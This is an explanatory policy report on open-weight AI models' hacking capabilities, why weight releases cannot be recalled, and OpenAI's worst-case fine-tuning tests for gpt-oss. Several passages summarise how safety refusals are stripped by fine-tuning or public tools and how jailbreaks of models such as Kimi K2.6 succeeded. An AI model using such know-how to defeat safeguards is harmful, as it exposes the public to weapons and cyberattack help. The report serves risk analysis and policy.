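Private testers have found a similar pattern. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes Kimi K3 as much more reliable over long attacks than GLM-5.2, but records no confirmed success for it on Irregular's hardest set of tests. The testing company Vals found a smaller gap in tests on two simulated company networks. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives and a restricted OpenAI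 model met 81%. On the harder network, where the model had to get from one company's systems into another's, DeepSeek's model scored 21 out of 31 and OpenAI's scored 27. A run cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

### GLM-5.3 and Epoch AI's hacking index

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and by October it was the best open model on a version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index built from security tests. It scored 160, while the best closed models in October scored 171. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists GPT-5.4 at 157 (March), GPT-5.5 at 162 (April) and Mythos Preview at 165 (April). Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

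Epoch AI and AISI measure the lag from different dates. Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months counts back from October, about two months after GLM-5.3 came out, while AISI's figure of four months on short tasks counts from a model's release. Measured from its release, GLM-5.3 was four to five months behind GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so Epoch AI's longer figure is not evidence that the lag grew over the summer.

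Anthropic's tests put GLM-5.3 closer still to Mythos Preview. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that in 410 attempts at the ExploitBench flaws, GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete exploits and Mythos Preview produced 56. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was arguing that the release was dangerous, so it had a reason to stress the similarity. Even so, the institutes' July table showed no complete exploits by an open model, and GLM-5.3, released in August, produced dozens in Anthropic's tests. The set-ups differed, but that alone is hard to accept as the explanation for such a large change.

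### Why a jump upsets the forecast

AISI's July figures show how long open models took to match closed models from before April 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen since it began testing. No open model had matched them by July, so the lag behind them was still unknown. AISI warned that its result was "not predictive" of whether open models would repeat the jumps.

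Open models might have needed roughly 4 to 17 months to match Mythos Preview's hacking scores. Epoch AI estimated in June that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in these scores, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. If open models had kept following the old trend, four months behind, they would have needed 11 months (4 + 7), until March 2027, or between 7 and 17 months using the ends of Epoch AI's interval. If open developers could copy whatever caused the jump, they might have needed only the usual four months, until August 2026.

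GLM-5.3, released in August, scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index and nearly matched it in Anthropic's count of exploits. Open developers seem to have copied most of Mythos Preview's jump at about the usual speed. But this is only one case, and the next jump may depend on something harder to copy, such as much more compute.

Models' hacking ability has already jumped again. On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no way in built on purpose. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no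 model released in 2026 would break into it.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several gaps in the test, including disabled safeguards, no human defenders, and a configuration mistake that gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI still regards the results as a minimum for what the models can do.

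Peter Haigh, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), forecast that open models would probably match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability during 2027. He assumed that open models trail closed ones by four to six months, slightly less than AISI's published range. Astra came out in September 2026, so a lag of that length would strictly mean January to March 2027. Haigh was wise to allow the whole year, since AISI's staff had just misjudged how fast closed models were improving, even though they test those models before launch.

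Measuring the next lag between open and frontier models will also require new tests. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. It scored 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. An open model that eventually reaches 100% on the old test could still be far behind on new flaws.

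### Measuring and warning

The British government uses these results to warn people and lets developers decide what to release. AISI often tests closed models before launch, but it doesn't license models. It published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said at the time that the report was meant to inform decision makers and not to recommend policy.

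AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* suggests that developers of open models remove dangerous material from the training data, let auditors modify a model to see how harmful it could become, and release the model in stages. It also lists keeping the weights private as an option if the risk is too high. AISI's researchers rate the first two measures among the most important, but describe their ratings as best guesses.

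In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads this as an admission that governments can no longer restrict strong hacking tools to well-meaning users. After the Astra tests, Haigh told British organisations to fix known flaws within hours instead of days, take offline any systems they can't protect, and review any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier.

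This approach is useful to a country that hosts few of the leading developers. Britain can't order Moonshot or Z.ai to delay a release, but it can test their models and tell hospitals and companies what to expect. An early warning lets defenders start work sooner, though it doesn't lengthen open models' lag behind the frontier.

Haigh's advice helps only if people act on it. He acknowledged that none of it was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. This suggests that many organisations had already heard the advice and not followed it. He also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

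The institutes also have to keep pace with releases. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after the weights came out, and the four days' notice on Kimi K3 was too short for most defensive work. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights had been public for a month by early December 2026, and neither institute appears to have published a test of it. The main evidence about its hacking ability comes from Moonshot, which removed cyberattack data from the model's training data. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that it scored 81.0% on the company's internal test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. Because Moonshot used its own test, those scores can't be compared directly with AISI's or Epoch AI's results, and they don't show how far the model trails the best closed models.

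## Why a release cannot be undone

Government testers often publish their results after a model is already in use. If the model is closed, its developer can still tighten the safeguards or take the model offline. The developer of an open-weight model can do this only on its own servers. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that once someone downloads the weights, the developer can no longer control that copy in any of the ways a host can.

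| What the developer wants to do | Closed model | Downloaded copy of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| See how people use it | Can screen requests and usually keeps records | Sees nothing |
| Fix a fault | One update reaches everyone | Can publish a new version, which users may ignore |
| Ban a user | Can close the account, though the person may open another | Has no account to close |
| Withdraw the model | Can switch it off for everyone | Can stop offering it, but existing copies keep working |

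Some developers of open models, such as Moonshot, also sell access to them and can monitor and ban their customers. But a banned customer can still download the same model.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. In August, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that this release could not be reversed. People were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month.

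### What a closed developer can see

A developer has to notice misuse before it can ban anyone. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development, although the company doesn't claim that any of them meant harm. The first case began in May 2026, when an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military institute, aimed to alter how easily a mosquito-borne virus spreads and evades the immune system.

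Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. They banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the users' locations, and told the authorities and other AI companies. If the request had gone to a downloaded model, nobody would have seen it.

The ban achieved less than the discovery. Banning someone from one model does little if another will answer the same question, and the platform's operator had access again within days. The operator later changed the service so that more permissive models handled requests Claude would refuse.

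Filters worked better in the second case. A researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the filters on its stronger ones block such work. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical. It is judging its own safeguards, but it also admits that in other cases the filters let such work through because the same research could lead to medicines.

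Closing an account does not stop a model that runs on the user's own hardware, as a case from Mali shows. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic closed the account, which ended Claude's help with the engineering, but the platform kept running because it used a language model on the agency's own premises.

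Developers can also detect misuse more easily in closed models, so reported cases skew toward those models. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 after finding them through automated safeguards and investigations. No developer can produce such a count for downloaded copies of its model, so a shortage of reported cases involving open models is weak evidence that their misuse is rare.

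### Copies outlive the official page

In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers. Within days someone had posted the full model on BitTorrent, where users download files from one another, so there was no central server to switch off. Vice reported that Meta appeared to be filing takedown requests, but those could only affect websites, not the copies on people's own machines.

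In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask how the company had tried to prevent the leak of LLaMA and what it had done since (U.S. Senate, 2023). They argued that, at least for the time being, developers could update and control closed models more effectively. They cited Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had built from LLaMA and taken down shortly after release, partly because it gave false information. Taking Alpaca down did not affect the leaked copies of LLaMA, which nobody could switch off.

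The leak also shows why it is hard to share weights with only a limited group, since one careless or dishonest recipient is enough to leak them. If 1,000 researchers each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing on the file, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them did.

Developers who publish weights deliberately can't get them back either. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an image generator from 2022. Stanford researchers found that the database used to train it and similar models contained links to sexual images of children. One of the researchers called for developers to withdraw the models. In August 2024, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. The company described this as the planned retirement of models that nobody was actively maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training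 source, researchers say*.

Anyone can still download the model from Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page on Hugging Face. The file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, matches that of Runway's original, so the two files are identical. Comfy-Org, which makes image-generation software, gives ordinary reasons for keeping it, such as testing how newer software works with old models. Many people have harmless reasons to keep old weights, and anyone with worse intentions can use their copies.

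Casper and colleagues report that altered open image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

### The Financial Times test

Surviving copies matter more because their safeguards can be removed. In May 2026 the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice tested models whose safeguards had been removed. According to the story, republished by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the Financial Times used a publicly available tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3. This took less than ten minutes and needed no specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison.

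The testers also tried an altered version of Google's Gemma 3. It answered a question about spreading a toxic gas through a crowded room, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories about child sexual abuse.

The test shows that refusals are easy to remove, but it doesn't show how much the answers would help a criminal. The newspaper didn't report whether the answers were accurate or included anything someone couldn't find in a library.

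Most people who want an altered model can download one that someone else has made. The tool's creator said that people had used it to produce more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, but CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a search term for models with their refusals removed.

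Google replied that the technique is a known problem for all open models and that it evaluates its models rigorously before launch. A person close to Meta said the company also assesses models before release, and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient safeguards. Both answers rely on decisions made before release, which is reasonable because neither company can do much afterwards. GitHub, which hosted the tool, said it allows code that people could use to develop malware because such code has educational value and helps security researchers.

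### Why refusals are shallow

A language model gains most of its knowledge in the first and longest stage of training, from an enormous collection of text. The developer then trains it on far fewer examples so that it is useful and declines dangerous requests. This later training mostly changes how the model responds and leaves its knowledge of chemistry or biology largely intact. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is difficult to remove once a model has learned it.

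Undoing refusals takes little work, which supports this explanation. Toh and Jain cite one experiment that did it with about a hundred examples, and another in which researchers reversed the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200. A hundred examples are far too few to teach a model chemistry, so the model must already have had the knowledge.

Refusals can also weaken by accident. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests how well safeguards survive changes to a model, cites several studies in which even harmless fine-tuning destabilised those safeguards. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could make it less safe without intending to or noticing.

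*TamperBench* warns that developers often test only the original model, which can make its safeguards look stronger than they are. Toh and Jain add that no mechanism ensures anyone tests modified versions before people use them. A developer can better gauge the danger by fine-tuning its own model for harmful purposes before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Filters that run alongside the model don't solve the problem, because whoever runs it can leave them out. AISI still thinks developers should consider supplying them, since they can prevent accidents and stop unsophisticated users.

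### Attempts to make safeguards last

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. In one approach, the developer simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that such fine-tuning has less effect. If this worked well, removing the safeguards would take more data and computing power than it was worth to an attacker.

Such defences resist a little fine-tuning, but *A Few Steps Further* (2026) finds that they erode when the attacker continues training. AISI reports that attackers need only minutes and a few dozen examples to undo the methods it knows of. Bengio and colleagues add that safeguards are still hard to test reliably, so nobody can be sure how well a promising method would withstand real attackers.

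Attackers also have the advantage of acting after the developer, who can't strengthen a defence in a file that has already been downloaded. They can try one method after another on a private copy with no risk of a ban.

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make the work burdensome enough to deter people. Even then, the protection is limited because one person can do the work and share the result. The toolmaker's figures come to about 3,700 downloads per altered model, so if a better defence raised the cost of removing the safeguards from $200 to $20,000, the cost per download would be only about $5. A high cost would do more to stop an attacker who works alone and can't find an altered copy.

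The protection seems to last longer when dangerous material is left out of the training data, because an attacker then has to teach the model something it never learned.

### How permanent a release is in practice

Nobody can recall every copy of a released model, but a copy is dangerous only if someone can find it, can run it and has a reason to use it.

Hosting sites can make models harder to find. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual misusers, though not to motivated ones, who can get copies elsewhere. 404 Media reported that after one site deleted models that generated images of real people, users uploaded them to another site under uninformative names.

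Delisting also works better if it happens early. gpt-oss-120b gets 3 million downloads a month, or about 700,000 a week. Many are probably automated or repeated, but even a site that delisted the model within a week would leave many copies behind. Delisting can slow a model's spread and reduce casual misuse, but it only slightly weakens the claim that release is irreversible.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle for the largest models. Most people can use Kimi K3 only through a hosting company, which can close their accounts, and this restores some of the control that the developer gave up. But a banned customer can try another company, perhaps in another country, and well-funded groups can run the model privately. The need for hardware therefore considerably weakens the claim that a release cannot be undone, but only for ordinary users of a very large model, and perhaps only for a year or so,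 until a smaller model has similar abilities.

Most users move on to better models. Comfy-Org describes Stable Diffusion 1.5 as several generations out of date. AISI suggests that developers who withdraw a harmful model could speed up the switch by offering a safer replacement. But that doesn't appeal to someone who wants a model without safeguards. Stanford's researchers called the old, lightly filtered Stable Diffusion the most popular model for generating explicit images.

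Some dangerous abilities go out of date faster than others. Defenders can usually fix known software flaws much faster than they can develop a vaccine, so the permanence of a release matters less for hacking than for biological weapons.

Closed models' weights can also be stolen, which narrows the difference between the two kinds of release. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft, but they warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A stolen model would be as hard to recall as a published one, and could be more dangerous because closed models are more capable on average and their developers haven't prepared them for open release. For now, the risk of theft is a reason to protect closed models better, and doesn't show that keeping weights private is pointless.

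Users can also jailbreak a closed model, which means tricking it into ignoring its safeguards. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measured the cost of doing this reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each, not much more than researchers had spent undoing Llama 2's safety training. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. A badly protected closed model may be little safer than an open one at a given moment, but its developer can still improve the protection for everyone.

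Jailbreaks work on open models too. In September 2026 the security company Mindgard bypassed the refusals of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and got information about bombs and chemical weapons from it, without changing its weights. Mindgard reported the problem to Moonshot and had received no reply when CBS News covered it in October. Moonshot could block the jailbreak on its own service, but copies already downloaded would remain vulnerable unless their owners replaced them.

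## OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss

Because nobody can recall a released model, its developer has to work out beforehand how dangerous other people could make it. OpenAI tried to do this for gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025 as its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger model for biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and compared the result with a closed model and with open models that were already available. They concluded that the release would add little risk. The test was more demanding than earlier practice, but when each release is judged only against existing models, a long series of releases can pass even as the total risk grows.

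### The delay and the two questions

OpenAI planned to publish the models in July 2025. Days before the launch, chief executive Sam Altman postponed it without setting a new date so that staff could run more safety tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes the researcher Aidan Clark on why this launch was different: "This one can't be deprecated."

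OpenAI released the two models on 5 August. gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion weights and runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 gigabytes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reports that the larger model nearly matches o4-mini, one of the company's closed models, on reasoning tests.

OpenAI's internal policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, defines a danger level called High, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The larger model did not reach High in its released form. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore focuses on whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach High, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

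### Testing the worst case

Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) point out that a determined attacker would not use the model as released. They imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software, relevant data and at least a million dollars for computing. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train a finished one much further.

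To simulate an attacker, the researchers first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and its general ability held up. They then made one version for biology and another for hacking. They trained the biology version on specialist material and taught it to search the web more effectively. They trained the hacking version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a program to find hidden text.

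They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model about four months older. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so a weaker model should be below High too. They also tested three Chinese open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The main biology results are below.

| Test | Expert benchmark | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
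|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on creating a biological threat | 20% | Above | Lower | About the same |
| Multiple choice on hands-on laboratory knowledge | 80% | Below | About the same | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below | Lower | Clearly above all three |

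Wallace and colleagues put the fine-tuned model one point ahead of o3 on laboratory knowledge, whereas the model card puts o3 ahead. The paper's results are for a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card's are for the released one, but a one-point difference hardly matters anyway. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search.

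Fine-tuning improved the model's hacking much less. On professional-level challenges it scored 3 points below o3, and neither model completed an attack on any of OpenAI's five simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional set, which is probably too many to go unnoticed on a live network.

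OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved the amount used from several biology datasets. But in the tests, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had not gone through the same reduction. Other teams have had more success with filtering, and Casper and colleagues suggest that the results depend heavily on how a developer does it.

### Was the model below the danger threshold?

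Wallace and colleagues say two findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. The fine-tuned model was weaker than o3, which put it below the High capability threshold. Existing open models were also nearly as capable, so the release added little.

Outsiders cannot fully check the first part, because OpenAI has not published the scores at which it would rate a model High. METR (2025), one of three outside reviewers of the method, asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them.

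o3 was already close to the safety threshold. By METR's count, it had beaten the expert benchmark on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. The conclusion that a weaker model was safe therefore depended heavily on its difficulty finding errors in laboratory procedures.

How the models compared with experts also depended on which expert score OpenAI used. On the laboratory-knowledge test, taking the experts' most common answer to each question gave a score of 80%, which no model reached. Every model beat the 63% scored by an expert at the 80th percentile.

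In July 2025, OpenAI also began treating ChatGPT Agent, a newer closed product, as High in biology. If the researchers had compared gpt-oss with that product, a lower score would not have shown that gpt-oss was below High. Being weaker than a closed model is evidence of safety only if the closed model would be safe to release openly.

OpenAI's tests may also have underestimated the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly small datasets and simple tools, and did not try restoring the filtered material through further large-scale training. METR notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider a better-funded group, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the result. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) finds that developers routinely leave their assumptions about attackers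 vague, though OpenAI did state its own and clarified them after reviewers asked.

The outside review helped, but it was limited. The three reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent. For example, OpenAI added a test of laboratory errors because the answers to ProtocolQA might have been in the models' training data. But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, considered only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI also had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft's treatment of the thresholds, although METR says its conclusions did not change.

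### Did the release add little?

The second part of OpenAI's case is about marginal risk, which counts only the risk a release adds, and the evidence for it is fairly good. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss extra training and web search but gave the rival open models neither in most of the tests. An attacker could have improved those models too, so the real difference was probably smaller than the difference in scores. Even so, gpt-oss was clearly better at finding errors in unpublished procedures, and the researchers accept that the release may have added a small amount of biological capability.

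Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to use. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are several times larger than gpt-oss-120b and need far more hardware. A small group that could not run either might be able to run gpt-oss-120b on one 80-gigabyte chip, so the model could add more for that group than a comparison of scores suggests. Wallace and colleagues say they did not measure ease of use.

The models OpenAI used for comparison also changed during testing. At first it mainly used DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Then Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that both were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. If OpenAI had published on its original schedule, the same model would have looked like a bigger advance. Counting the new models was reasonable because attackers could download them by August.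 But this approach also lets a developer make a release look safer by delaying it until rivals release comparable models.

A small added risk still needs a benefit to justify it. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that open models at about this level of capability reduce the risk of people losing control of AI, mainly because outside researchers can study and modify them freely. The post says this depends on estimates it does not fully defend. OpenAI made gpt-oss more useful for such research by not training the models to tidy up their written reasoning, so that outsiders could study whether it reveals misbehaviour.

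On the published evidence, OpenAI's decision looks reasonable for August 2025. The comparison with other open models was sound enough, and the weakest point was that nobody outside the company could see the danger threshold.

### How small steps add up

The main objection is the "boiling frog" effect, which arises if every developer reasons this way. In a hypothetical example, a test measures how much a model helps an attacker, and the best open model scores 50. Developers may publish a new model if it scores at most 5 points above the best open model so far.

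| Release | Score | Rise over the previous best | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 58 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 63 | 5 | 13 |
| 4 | 67 | 4 | 17 |
| 5 | 72 | 5 | 22 |
| 6 | 76 | 4 | 26 |
| 7 | 81 | 5 | 31 |

Every release passes, yet together they raise the score by 31 points, more than six times the permitted step. Nobody ever decided that a rise this large was acceptable. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of open releases could reach High without any single large jump.

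The rule is also easy to get around. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* points out that a developer can make a large increase acceptable by taking smaller steps. In its example, a developer could not immediately publish a model that scores 58, but could publish a version that scores 54 and then the better one a week later. The post adds that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% a month, the total rises by about 10%. That estimate is too high if several companies publish similar models at once, because the later ones then add little, but having more developers still creates more chances to raise the risk in small steps.

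Standards can also slip suddenly. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that if companies judge their risk against one another's, one company that weakens its precautions could lead many others to do the same at once.

Hacking ability has already followed a similar path. In August 2025, gpt-oss and o3 both failed on all of OpenAI's simulated networks. Less than a year later, Kimi K3, an open model, completed the British government's 32-step network attack test. The two tests used different networks, but models did get better at hacking, and no developer or government ever decided that anyone should be able to download a model that can do this.

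### A ceiling, a frozen baseline or a review

A fixed ceiling would stop the series. If experts judged that the model starts to give attackers serious help at 75, the first five releases would go ahead and the sixth would not, whatever rivals had published. OpenAI's High level works like this in principle, so the objection is weaker against gpt-oss than against a release that a developer defends only by comparison with other models. But if the ceiling is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the company has moved it.

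Another option is to compare every release with the technology available at one fixed date in the past. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the riskiest models already available. It finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and recommends that developers state which one they chose.

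In the example, allowing a total rise of 25 points over a frozen baseline of 50 is the same as setting a ceiling of 75. The frozen baseline may be easier to apply, because testers can measure how much more a novice achieves with a new model than with older tools without first agreeing on which score is dangerous. But it is misleading as the only basis for a release decision. Once a model that scores 76 is public, blocking another that scores 76 does little to reduce the danger, even though both are 26 points above the baseline. Developers could report both how much the release adds to what is already public and how far the total has risen above the baseline.

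Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of whether the threshold should change in light of the cumulative trend. A review after the fourth release in the example would find a rise of 17 points and could lead to a stricter rule for the fifth, but nobody could withdraw the first four. Reviews therefore need to happen well before the total reaches a dangerous level. They could also justify a higher ceiling if defences improve, for example through better screening of orders by companies that make synthetic DNA.

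A ceiling adopted by one company does not bind the others. If the sixth developer in the example holds back its model and a rival publishes a similar one, the restraint has only delayed the release of such a model.

### What other developers did next

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without evaluations comparable to OpenAI's. They also criticise OpenAI for comparing gpt-oss with a baseline that keeps changing, relying on its own framework and having no external oversight. The last criticism is a little harsh given the outside reviews, but none of the reviewers could have stopped the release. People soon published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with refusals removed, as OpenAI had assumed they would.

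Developers still had no common standard in February 2026, when *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found that safety practices differed widely between developers and between countries. Researchers, however, had begun to take up the method. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Casper and colleagues say that tests of modified models are necessary for judging real risks, and they list how to improve these tests among the field's unsolved problems.

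Outside testers can also download the weights and run such tests on models whose developers did not, but by then attackers can download the weights too. The work also takes a lot of resources, and even OpenAI said it lacked the capacity to fine-tune every rival model for its comparison.

Later in 2026, a framework by the Chinese developer Z.AI and Concordia AI cited OpenAI's experiments and called worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning necessary before an open release. It also said that developers should repeat the affected tests after any material change to a model's training, tools or form of release, and set lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones.

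The same framework recommends lighter measures, such as simpler evaluations and self-governance, for models well below the closed frontier. This would spare many small developers an expensive test, but it again measures risk against a moving baseline. As the frontier advances, new models can remain well below it and still be much more dangerous than gpt-oss was. The framework also sets red lines for unacceptable outcomes that don't depend on the frontier, but a simplified evaluation might not reveal that a model had crossed one.

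## Chinese developers' limits on GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In the second half of 2026, two Chinese developers took steps to limit the use of their models for hacking before publishing the weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks in August while security partners tested the model. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in the autumn. The delay was short, and outsiders can't easily tell what it achieved. Removing data is more promising because the effect can survive fine-tuning, but Kimi K3.1 Pro was still much better at hacking than its predecessor. In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on advanced models, though it has so far let open releases continue.

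### A two-week delay for GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company planned to spend two weeks testing and strengthening the safeguards before publishing the weights, because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner, an AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, as saying that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before.

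Tse and colleagues describe a sequence in which partners tested the model first, other users then got access through Z.ai's servers, and the weights came last. The second stage came soon. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists subscriptions from $18 a month before the weights were released. eWeek reports that Z.ai reserved the most sensitive exploit features for its partners and added safeguards that reject malicious requests. During those two weeks, the public mainly lacked the chance to remove the safeguards. The delay covered only the full-size model, since Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, in the meantime.

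Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, without building a new base model. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives these scores.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| Developing exploits (ExploitBench) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| Exploits within six hours, out of 869 tasks (ExploitGym) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

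GLM-5.3 had caught up with leading closed models at finding vulnerabilities, but not at exploiting them. Z.ai writes in the model's card that its hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities, but according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the surprise was how much better it also became at exploiting them.

Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score in about two months through further training alone. The model's weights had been public since June, so another company or a government with similar resources could have tried the same thing. Tests of GLM-5.2 as released were therefore a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could train it to do.

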